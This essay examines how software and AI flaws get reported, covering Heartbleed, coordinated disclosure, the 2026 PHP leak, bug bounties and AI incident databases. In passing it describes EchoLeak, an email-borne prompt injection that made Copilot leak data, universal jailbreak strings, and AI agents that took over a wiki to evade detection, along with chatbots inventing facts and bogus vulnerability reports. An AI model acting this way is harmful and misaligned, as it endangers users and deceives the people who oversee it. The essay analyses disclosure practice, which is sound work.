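Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is a hard case for Linus's law. OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. Its "heartbeat" feature lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short text and states its length, and the second sends the text back. From March 2012, OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was true. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, including passwords. Anyone could read the code, but nobody reported the mistake until April 2014. The internet company Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable by then.

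Millions of people relied on OpenSSL, but hardly anyone was reading its code. One person worked on it full time, and donations came to about $2,000 a year. An engineer at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the Heartbleed flaw, and both reported it. Unless someone had found it earlier and kept quiet, it went unreported because too few people were looking, and a better reporting channel would not have exposed it any sooner.

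Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's law on the core of Red Hat's version of Linux. They used the project's records to count how many developers had changed each file. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer. A follow-up, *Strengthening the empirical analysis* (2010), added the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark, and again linked vulnerabilities to files changed by many developers.

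These results are weaker evidence against Raymond than they seem. Unlike people who only read a file, people who edit it can add mistakes. Complicated files probably attract more developers and also contain more mistakes. Researchers can also count only the vulnerabilities that somebody has found, so a file with many readers may look worse because its readers found more.

In *How Shallow is a Bug?*, van Liere (2009) studied reporters and developers separately, using ten years of data on the Firefox browser. Developers repaired bugs faster when the community had more people reporting them, and more slowly when it had gained developers. In a study of 1,016 Android bugs, Datta and colleagues found that developers with more connections to colleagues resolved bugs faster, while those who linked otherwise separate colleagues took longer. Both studies measured how long reported bugs took to resolve,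 so they don't show how many bugs people saw and never reported.

### Who sends the useful reports

Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, lets anyone file a report in its public bug tracker. In *user feedback in software evolution*, Ko and Chilana (2010) studied 11 years of these reports, focusing on about 150,000 people who had reported problems but had never been assigned any to fix. Most of them sent non-issues that turned into technical support, duplicates that added little, or requests for narrow, expert features. The reports that led to changes came from a much smaller group of experienced, frequent reporters, mostly before the first full release of Firefox. Ko and Chilana concluded that open reporting is mainly valuable as a way to recruit talented reporters.

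The low yield also hurts the people who report bugs. Mozilla's *End-User Bugs on Bugzilla* (2011) acknowledged that users soon feel ignored when they can see their report sitting untouched, and that bugs seemed to be either "quickly fixed" or "never fixed".

A campaign that asks everyone to report AI failures could run into the same problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that it brings in 5,000 reports, each takes 20 minutes to sort, and 2% lead to a fix. The developer then spends about 17 hours sorting reports for each fix. If 20 experienced members instead send ten reports each and half lead to a fix, the developer gets the same 100 fixes with 40 minutes of sorting for each. A campaign should therefore look for the few newcomers who send good reports and encourage them to continue, rather than try to collect as many reports as possible.

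I don't think the Mozilla result justifies refusing reports from everyone else, though. Van Liere found no evidence that bugs from experienced reporters got fixed faster, so experience may matter more for finding a real bug than for getting it fixed quickly. Duplicate reports are also more useful for AI than for conventional software, since developers may need many examples of the same failure. And if Mozilla's useful reports came early because a new product has more undiscovered bugs, each new AI model may bring another period of useful reports.

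### Coordinated disclosure step by step

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a vulnerability tells the maker privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. The usual steps are:

1. *Private notice.* The finder writes to the maker through a private form or address. This keeps the flaw from attackers, and spares the finder public embarrassment if the report turns out to be wrong.
2. *Acknowledgement.* The maker confirms that it has the report and says when to expect a verdict. The finder then knows that the report hasn't disappeared into an unread inbox.
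3. *Triage.* The maker tries to reproduce the flaw, checks that it counts as a vulnerability and judges how serious it is. A finder who isn't sure can leave that judgement to someone better placed to make it.
4. *Fix.* Developers write and test a repair in private. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns them not to put it in public code early, because the title of a code change can give the flaw away.
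5. *Deadline.* The finder tells the maker at the start when the details will become public. This gives the finder some power over a maker that would rather ignore the problem.
6. *Publication.* The maker releases the fix with a description of the flaw, and usually credits the finder. Users can protect themselves, and anyone else who has seen the flaw learns that somebody reported it.

Much of the work of handling vulnerability reports is triage. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, counts 15 vulnerabilities published between July 1 and mid-October, and 106 reports the team closed because they were not vulnerabilities, were duplicates or didn't reproduce. Daubois asks reporters for the smallest script that triggers the problem and, above all, for its impact, meaning what an attacker controls and gains. Reporters leave out the impact most often, although it determines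 how severe the flaw is.

If the maker doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinating centre such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff look for someone at the company who will respond, pass on the report, and normally publish after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. They can withhold the finder's name, which helps people who fear legal threats. When a flaw affects several products, they can also contact the makers so the finder doesn't have to. Codenomicon reported Heartbleed to Finland's national cyber security centre, which contacted OpenSSL.

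The CVE catalogue gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, so that finders, makers and users can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. An observer can search it before writing a report. Many makers, including the PHP project, assign CVE numbers for their own software, so they don't have to wait for another organization to do it.

When an organization publishes a security contact, anyone who finds a vulnerability knows where to report it. Websites can list the contact in a file called security.txt, which has had a standard format since 2022, and open-source projects often use a file called SECURITY.md. Neither takes long to write, yet more than a third of the AI companies in Piao and colleagues' sample had no reporting channel.

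Coordinated disclosure helps only people who already know that they have found something, and its secrecy may even strengthen diffusion of responsibility among them.

### Deadlines and attackers

Publishing a flaw seems to make companies fix it faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a vulnerability became public, a company that had not yet patched it was almost two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If an unpublished flaw had a 1% chance of being patched each day, publication would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. But people don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws that become public.

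The threat of publication may be enough to get makers to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. According to *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), makers fixed 351 of the 376 flaws reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. These figures have no comparison group without a deadline, and companies may respond faster to Google than to a hobbyist.

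The objection to publication is that it also informs attackers. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found that attacks on vulnerabilities rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. Attacks also rose, on a smaller scale, after a flaw in cPanel, software for managing web hosting, was disclosed in 2026. rfxn's *cpanel sessionscribe field notes* describe 17 days of quiet probing before the company's announcement and a 72-hour surge of attacks after it. The earlier probing shows that secrecy had not completely protected users.

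Whether a disclosure deadline helps depends on how often makers miss it and how much more harm a flaw does once attackers know about it. In an invented example, a secret flaw does one unit of harm a day, and a maker with no deadline takes 150 days to fix it. With a 90-day deadline, nine makers in ten finish in 50 days. The tenth misses the deadline, and its flaw stays public and unpatched for another 30 days. If a public flaw does 20 units of harm a day, the deadline reduces the average harm from 150 units to 114. If a public flaw does more than 32 units a day, the deadline increases the average harm. A deadline therefore works best when makers believe the flaw will be published on time and almost always fix it before then.

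Publishing a patch carries a similar risk, because attackers can study what it changed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patching a previously unknown vulnerability caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. Those attacks only work against people who haven't installed the patch, so software makers try to have it ready for everyone at the same time.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

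In October 2026, PHP's maintainers tried to do this for software that runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. A developer working for the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds the language's development, had found the underlying problem two years earlier. When a request ran out of its allotted memory, PHP could leave a piece of data half built and later treat it as complete. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), every repair the security team considered had serious drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw. The team worked by consensus and couldn't settle on a repair, so work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

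On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The fix became the foundation's top security priority and came out 71 days later. This fits the idea that software makers fix flaws faster when outsiders report them, since nobody outside the project was waiting for an answer in 2024. But the August reports also supplied the missing proof that the flaw was dangerous, which might have been enough to speed up the fix even without a publication date.

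The flaw stayed secret until October 20, two days before the planned release. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) traces the leak to a forum post that gave the CVE numbers of the flaw and a related one. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The PHP Foundation also accuses Chainguard, a distributor that had received the patch in advance, of publishing it before the agreed time. Chainguard did not respond when Greig asked about this (*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026).

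PHP moved the release forward by only one day. Distributors were still packaging the fix, so releasing it at once would have left many users with no easy way to update (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Meanwhile, site owners had to rely on rumours, and hundreds of sites went offline. The most common advice was to turn off a setting for tracking uploads. That setting mattered only for the related flaw (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*).

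Some attackers may not have needed the leak. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on October 17. Either someone had already revealed the flaw or an attacker had found it independently.

The damage seems to have been limited. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes a security company that found evidence of a campaign that had taken control of 25 servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass attacks. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. I would be cautious about crediting the disclosure process, because the attack relies on hitting the same part of a server's memory twice, which is hard on a busy site where other visitors' requests keep changing the order.

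The case is better evidence that a secret is harder to keep when more organisations share it. If each organisation independently has a 98% chance of keeping quiet, a secret shared by ten organisations will stay secret 82% of the time, and one shared by 50 only 36% of the time.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

Some AI flaws fit this procedure well. In 2025, Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let the sender of an email trick the assistant into leaking private data, and gave it a CVE number. EchoLeak fit because it gave outsiders access to private data and Microsoft could fix it on its own servers. Many other AI failures differ in at least one important way.

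A programmer can usually identify the faulty lines in software and test the repair, though patches can still fall short. A month after the PHP release, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a new flaw that reopened the same route. Flaws in AI models often have no clean patch. Retraining a model may only make a bad answer rarer, and to be 95% sure that the answer now appears less than once in 10,000 tries, a developer needs about 30,000 tries without seeing it. A 90-day deadline is hard to apply if nobody can tell when the flaw is fixed.

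However, fixes can be easier to distribute for AI. The developer of a hosted chatbot can change it for every user at once. By contrast, Cisco's security researchers, cited by Greig, estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get the patch. Fixes to open-weight models, like PHP patches, may not reach every user.

The same flaw can also appear in many models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes strings of odd characters that made open models answer requests they should refuse, and that often worked on other companies' chatbots too. Heartbleed also affected many products, but they shared one piece of faulty code, so one repair and one CVE number were enough. Models from different companies may share only a tendency that comes from similar training. The finder then has to notify many developers, each of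 which must make its own repair, and the flaw becomes harder to keep secret.

Many AI failures also depend on context, unlike a PHP flaw that lets a stranger take over a server, which is a flaw whatever the website is about. A dose of paracetamol that is right for an adult can kill a cat, so the developer can't judge a model's answer about dosage without knowing what the user asked and what the app was for.

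Finally, people may disagree about whether a model has failed at all. PHP has a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability, but no such policy could settle whether a chatbot's joke was offensive or its refusal too cautious. Ordinary software has some of this problem too. Chilana, Ko and Wobbrock (2010), in *Understanding Expressions of Unwanted Behaviors in Open Bug Reporting*, classified 1,000 Mozilla reports and found that users often described a bug as a violation of their own expectations. Reporters can cite the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on how their models should behave, but people can still disagree about how those general principles apply.

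Secrecy also makes less sense for failures that nobody can exploit. Publishing the cat dose failure doesn't help attackers, and it warns other owners immediately. A public tracker would suit such failures better than a private inbox, and other observers could add their own examples.

### A disclosure process for AI flaws

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a way to adapt the software process to AI. It builds on the model card, in which a developer describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The proposal would extend the card so that reporters could show where a model departs from its stated purpose and limits. The scope of acceptable reports would grow as new problems emerged, and automated checks would help to verify the evidence. An independent panel would decide disputes between reporters and developers. This would partly replace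 the missing specification, but a developer could still avoid criticism by promising very little.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. There, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and could win money by showing that its documentation needed to change. A panel representing the model's own safety programme judged the submissions, so it was less independent than the one in the proposal. A successful report could lead to a clearer warning even if nobody knew how to repair the model.

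Companies and researchers have since built separate parts of such a system, including HackerOne's safe harbor and the FLARE-AI reporting form, but these don't yet form a common process.

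## Bug bounties

A bug bounty adds a payment to coordinated disclosure. The payment can persuade people to report flaws they would otherwise have ignored, and a large enough one also attracts people to look for flaws that nobody has noticed. In 2026, however, several well-known bounties stopped paying or stopped taking reports because AI tools had made reports so easy to produce that reviewers couldn't keep up.

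### From report to payment

A company that runs a bug bounty first publishes its *scope*, a list of the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. People then report flaws privately and reviewers triage the reports, as in any coordinated disclosure, but the reviewers also check whether each flaw is in scope and whether someone has already reported it. The payment depends largely on how severe the reviewers rate the flaw, and usually only the first valid report earns anything.

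Microsoft, Facebook and HackerOne started the Internet Bug Bounty in 2013 to reward reports about widely used open-source software. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) reports that the program paid outsiders $500 to $5,000 for an unknown vulnerability in the programming language Python. The paper's online appendix describes a user who reported a flaw on October 1, 2016. A maintainer wrote a fix within days, and the user claimed the bounty on October 11 and received $1,000 two months later. Later rules gave the finder 80% of each reward and the project 20%, but only after the project had fixed and published the flaw (HackerOne, 2026).

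A finder who disagrees with a verdict can ask for another review, but the company that judges the report is often also the one that would have to pay. Outside appeals exist for CVE numbers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data transfer tool curl, explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that if curl refuses a number to a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and someone else will assign one. That appeal doesn't decide whether the finder gets paid.

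### The race to be first

In the volunteer's dilemma, each observer gains by waiting for someone else to report. A prize for the first report makes waiting risky. In the earlier example, 10,000 users would each gain 5 from a fix and lose 20 by writing a report. If none of them can see whether anyone else has reported, and λ reports arrive on average, a user who reports can expect to win *B*(1 − e^(−λ))/λ of a prize *B*. With probability e^(−λ), nobody else reports, and the user's report brings them the benefit of 5. In equilibrium, the expected prize plus the expected benefit of 5e^(−λ) equals the cost of 20.

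With a prize of 100, an average of about five users report the flaw, and the chance that nobody does is below 1%. About four of them spend 20 each and win nothing. A prize of 25 also exceeds the cost of a report, but the flaw then goes unreported 47% of the time, because each user knows that someone else might report first and win the prize.

Many more people race to report a flaw first when reports cost less to produce. If an AI tool cuts the cost of a report from 20 to 2, a prize of 100 attracts about 50 reports of the same flaw. The race also discourages people from discussing what they have seen, because a forum member who posts a strange answer to ask whether others get it too may lose the prize to a reader who reports it first.

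### What bounties have bought

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the bounties for two web browsers over about three years. Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 reports about Chrome, and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 for 190 about Firefox. These reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security notices and 24% of those in Firefox's. The cost of both programmes compared favourably with that of hiring full-time researchers.

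These sums leave out the time engineers spent checking reports, including the worthless ones. Some finders would also have reported flaws without payment, so the bounties weren't necessarily the reason for every report they rewarded.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) explains why a bug bounty programme tends to lose its researchers. After the easy flaws are gone, the chance of finding another falls so quickly that a company can hardly raise its rewards fast enough to compensate. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to new programmes, where easy flaws remain. A company that wants an old product checked has to give them another reason to stay.

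### When insiders stop reporting

Payment may also change the behaviour of people who can't claim it. Zhou and colleagues studied Python's maintainers, who didn't claim the Internet Bug Bounty's rewards because they judged the reports. An independent panel chose Python for the bounty without telling the maintainers in advance, so they couldn't have changed their habits in anticipation. The study compared their monthly reports from 2012 to 2019 with those of maintainers of Java, a programming language the bounty didn't cover. The main analysis used 75 matched pairs of maintainers with similar earlier records.

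After the bounty began, bug reports from Python's maintainers fell 48% relative to those from Java's, and enhancement reports, which propose new features and never earned a bounty, fell 38%. The quality of their reports didn't clearly change. The unadjusted declines were smaller. Across all 92 Python maintainers in the data, bug reports dropped from 0.50 per person per month to 0.36 (29%) and enhancement reports from 0.42 to 0.32 (23%).

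Outsiders filed more bug reports, which nearly made up for the drop in maintainers' reports, so the total stayed about the same. The bounty seems to have changed who reported bugs more than the number of reports, although the paid reports may have uncovered more serious flaws. Enhancement reports fell overall because outsiders added only a few.

Zhou and colleagues propose that paid outsiders made bugs harder for maintainers to find, so maintainers hunted for them less. They argue that this left maintainers with fewer ideas for improvements, because hunting for bugs takes them into unfamiliar parts of the code, where they get such ideas. Maintainers did propose more enhancements in months when they reported more bugs, even when failures in Python's automated tests had prompted the extra bug reports. Most of the 13 maintainers who answered a survey agreed that reporting bugs helped them propose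 enhancements.

The evidence for the first part is weaker. It relies on a fall in bug reports that mention the automated tests, but maintainers have to write those reports, so they could have filed fewer because they lost motivation. Zhou and colleagues think this is unlikely because even maintainers who kept following new reports filed fewer of their own. But those maintainers could have stayed interested in the project and still resented doing unpaid work that strangers were paid to do.

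Economists use *crowding out* to mean that payment weakens a person's unpaid motives. In this case, outsiders received the payment, and the insiders did less. If the same happened on an AI forum, a bounty could attract outsiders while the experienced members, who know the models best, stopped investigating failures.

### What AI companies pay for

In November 2026, OpenAI quadrupled its rewards. It now pays up to $30,000 for critical vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, according to Schock (2026), in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000 (Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI also added temporary campaigns that pay more for flaws in new features, and a five-level loyalty scheme, which could counter the drift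 to newer programmes that Maillart and colleagues describe.

Google's AI bug bounty pays up to $20,000 and has a single table of rewards for security flaws and abuse, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems because it treats them as content issues, which users are supposed to report inside the product. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) write that Google received more than 140 reports in the first year it paid for flaws in its generative AI products, and that about one in six led to a change.

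Bug bounties pay little or nothing for reports of ordinary misbehaviour. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a court ruling hasn't found a security vulnerability, and very few AI companies accept reports of invented facts at all. The moderator of DseWiki probably wouldn't have qualified for a payment either, because they hadn't found a way to break into one of OpenAI's products.

Companies have paid for reports of some failures other than ordinary security bugs, mostly through narrow contests. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions. OpenAI offered the same amount that year to the first person who got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers with one prompt. The fixed list of questions made it fairly easy to judge whether someone had won.

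In 2021, Twitter ran a bounty for bias in its image-cropping code. It released the code and offered $3,500 for the best demonstration of harm. Bogdan Kulynych won by altering artificial faces and showing that the software favoured those that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. His finding was easier to check than most complaints of bias because entrants had the code and could measure how it scored each face.

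### The flood of 2026

curl started its bounty in April 2019. By October 2024, it had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them as vulnerabilities (Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*). AI chatbots then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. Some reports described functions that weren't in the code and crashes that had never happened. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, which Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". It also left HackerOne's platform, but returned in March without restoring the bounty.

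| Period | Volume of reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | About six a month | 15% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | More than twice the earlier rate | Fell below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Report quality did recover. In April, Stenberg wrote that false reports were no longer a problem, and that more of the reports that didn't identify vulnerabilities still described real bugs. By October, all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate (Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*).

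It isn't clear how much the end of payments had to do with this. AI tools improved over the same months, and people from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. But Google was still paying for reports about its open-source software in the autumn, and on October 1 it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for those products because it was getting more automated submissions and most were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Money may have kept bad reports coming. Curl and Google may also count differently, since curl separates ordinary bugs from worthless reports, whereas a bounty programme may reject both.

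The Internet Bug Bounty had already stopped taking submissions on March 27, after awarding more than $1.5 million (Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). HackerOne said the reason was that AI had helped people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, not that the reports were bad. This also ended payments for Node.js, software for running JavaScript on servers, whose volunteers have no budget for their own bounty. They still accept unpaid reports, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

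Better reports overloaded curl in a different way. By May, it was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July (*curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026)). In late October, it began asking people to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly so that more people could help, although this gave attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

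Anthropic's scanning service sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November. The project had requested the scan, and no bounty was involved. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, whereas people usually report something that went wrong for them. If machine-found flaws fill a developer's inbox, reports from people who saw a real failure may be delayed.

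### How more reports can mean fewer fixes

Finding flaws has become much cheaper than checking them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) cites a scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, before any fixes. At curl, a single report can take hours or days to assess.

As a made-up example, suppose a team has 80 hours a month to handle reports. Checking a report takes one hour, and fixing a real flaw takes four. In a normal month, the team gets 40 reports, ten of which describe real flaws. It spends 40 hours checking the reports and 40 hours fixing all ten flaws.

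Suppose submissions to a bug bounty double from 40 to 80, but only two of the extra reports describe real flaws, bringing the total to 12. If the team checks every report before fixing anything, it runs out of time and fixes nothing. It fixes more flaws by taking the reports in random order and fixing each flaw as it confirms it, but it still gets through only about 50 reports and fixes seven or eight of the 12 flaws.

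| Month | Reports | Real flaws | Reports checked | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Double, extra reports mostly bad | 80 | 12 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Double, extra reports as good as before | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Double, as good as before, but 90 minutes to check each | 80 | 20 | 32 | 8 |

The last two rows are closer to curl's situation since the spring. When the extra reports are as good as the old ones, the team fixes as many flaws as before, but ten others go unfixed every month. If AI also makes the reports longer and slower to check, the team fixes fewer flaws, even though the reporters are no less accurate.

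### Deposits, reputation and machine triage

A deposit makes careless reporting expensive. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and someone uses AI to produce reports at almost no cost, of which one in 100 is valid. Each report earns $10 on average, so it pays to send thousands. If the company requires a $20 deposit and returns it only for valid reports, the sender instead loses about $10 per report on average. Someone who is right one time in four still expects to make $235 per report. But a forum member who wants no reward and is right half the time would lose an average of $10 per report. A bounty that uses deposits should therefore waive them for people who decline the reward, and give their reports lower priority if necessary.

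Reputation thresholds have a similar drawback. Node.js now requires people who report vulnerabilities to have a minimum Signal, HackerOne's score for how well someone's earlier reports turned out. GitHub has split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Such rules make sense for professional bounty hunters but fit occasional observers poorly. Of the 9,668 outsiders who had sent Python a bug or enhancement report by the end of 2019, 78% had sent only one. Requiring a record of good reports would shut out most outsiders like these.

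Machine triage requires nothing from the reporter. In the month with 80 mostly bad reports, suppose software rejects three quarters of the bad ones and wrongly rejects one of the 12 real ones. The team then spends 28 hours checking the remaining 28 reports and 44 hours fixing 11 flaws, more than it fixes in a normal month, with eight hours to spare. However, the person who found the wrongly rejected flaw may never report another. The team could spend the spare hours checking a random sample of rejected reports.

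Software can run a test that is supposed to crash curl and check whether it does. Google now prefers short reports that contain little more than such a test (Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). Software is less reliable at judging whether a crash matters. Stenberg finds that AI is still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability, though so are human reporters. Triaging an AI failure such as an insulting answer consists almost entirely of this kind of judgement.

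### Failures worth paying for

A bounty suits a failure that a reviewer can check easily, that counts as one distinct flaw, and that occurs in a system whose owner can pay the bounty and fix the flaw. EchoLeak, the data leak in Microsoft's Copilot, meets these conditions. A universal jailbreak of a hosted model can also meet them if the company sets the test questions in advance.

Invented facts don't meet the second condition. If a chatbot makes up a source in 1% of its answers, a script that asks 100,000 questions will find about 1,000 examples. At $50 each, the company would pay $50,000 to learn about one tendency it probably already knew about. It could instead offer one prize for the best account of when the chatbot invents sources, as Twitter did for bias. But a contest doesn't help someone who notices a failure after it ends.

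The pet-care app that recommended paracetamol for cats fails the third condition if the volunteer who fine-tuned the model introduced the flaw. The volunteer has no budget, and the original developer has no reason to pay for someone else's mistake. An outside fund could pay, as the Internet Bug Bounty did, but it would have to fund the repair as well as the report, and someone would have to be willing to do the repair.

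## Incident databases and confidential reporting

People whose observations don't qualify for a bug bounty need somewhere else to report them. Public incident databases accept a wider range of failures, involving any company's AI, and anyone can search them to see whether an event is already known. But the people who run them don't pay for reports and can't make a developer fix anything.

### How an event gets into a database

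Sean McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes and nobody was keeping a record, as McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, now runs it. Anyone can submit a case through a web form, but the form asks for a published source, with its link, author, date and full text.

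An editor then decides whether the case qualifies. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence. The harm must also be unlikely to have happened in much the same way without the AI.

These rules exclude much of what forum members see. A wrong answer that nobody relied on usually counts as a product error or an "issue", the database's word for a hazard that hasn't yet led to an event. Mira knew that paracetamol kills cats, so the pet-care app's advice probably wouldn't qualify as an incident. If she had believed the app and a pharmacist had stopped her, the advice could have qualified as near harm, because someone outside the system would have prevented the harm. A failure that a built-in safeguard catches usually doesn't qualify.

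The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news articles, without submissions or human editors. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of 2025. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. AI models then select the events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles and checks whether the monitor already has the event. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles. At the time, it was developing a form for public submissions.

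| Database | How cases arrive | Who decides | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions with a published source, and editors' own searches | Editors | Events with harm or near harm; hazards as "issues" |
| OECD monitor | News feed | AI models | Events that caused harm or plausibly could |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions, mostly of news and trade press | Editors | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities |
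| AI Vulnerability Database | Public submissions | Its own reviewers | Vulnerabilities and hazards |

The AI Incident Database had numbered incidents up to 1828 by mid-November 2026, but it probably holds fewer separate incidents because editors retire duplicates. The OECD monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December. Its total is larger partly because software can process far more news than a few editors can, and partly because it includes events that harmed nobody and counts some events more than once.

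### Three entries for one wiki

The DseWiki case shows how the OECD monitor's automated process can go wrong. Copies of the monitor's pages from September 5, 6 and 8, 2026, contain three separate entries about the agents' takeover of the wiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start to May 2023, and another entry puts the events in spring 2024. Both dates are wrong, since the agents arrived in May 2026. The third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, gives no year and combines the case with the attack on Hugging Face. It also classes the wiki as "critical online infrastructure", although hardly anyone had edited it for years.

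The step that compares new summaries with existing ones must have failed to match these duplicates. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event first appears are likely to end up in a separate entry, but that can't explain these duplicates, because the story had broken only on September 4. The wrong years may have come from articles that gave a month but no year, so that the model had to infer the year. The OECD may have corrected the entries since.

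By contrast, the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page lists one incident, dated May 24, 2026, with three sources. We can't infer from one case how often either database makes mistakes, but it is a reason not to use the monitor's totals as counts of separate events. Three flawed entries are still useful to an observer who only wants to know whether anyone has heard about the wiki.

None of these entries existed while the moderator was deleting pages. A search in June would have found nothing, because the people running the databases learned of the case from the press in September.

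### What the news leaves out

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 source reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 10, 2025. Nearly all the sources were media reports in English. Journalists tend to cover surprising or controversial events, and only a small fraction of the events they cover reach the database.

An incident database built from news articles can badly misrepresent which failures are common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot causes ten dramatic failures in a year and 10,000 dull ones, such as wrong tax deadlines that cost people a small fine. The dull failures might do more harm in total. If journalists cover half of the dramatic failures and one in 5,000 of the dull ones, the database will contain five dramatic cases and two dull ones, so 71% of its cases will be dramatic, compared with 0.1%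 of actual failures.

Media interest also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's material into 14 themes and finds that some gain share of coverage while others lose it. Fewer entries about privacy could mean that AI systems are violating privacy less, or that journalists have moved on to other subjects.

Editors' choices also affect what the AI Incident Database records. Anyone can contribute, but most submitters have done so only once, while a handful have submitted hundreds of reports. The most prolific have had formal roles as editors. One of these submitters told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or they ran out of time.

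*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and then worked backwards through the local press. Kosovo probably doesn't have a tenth of the world's AI incidents, and a similar search elsewhere might find just as many cases that the international press missed.

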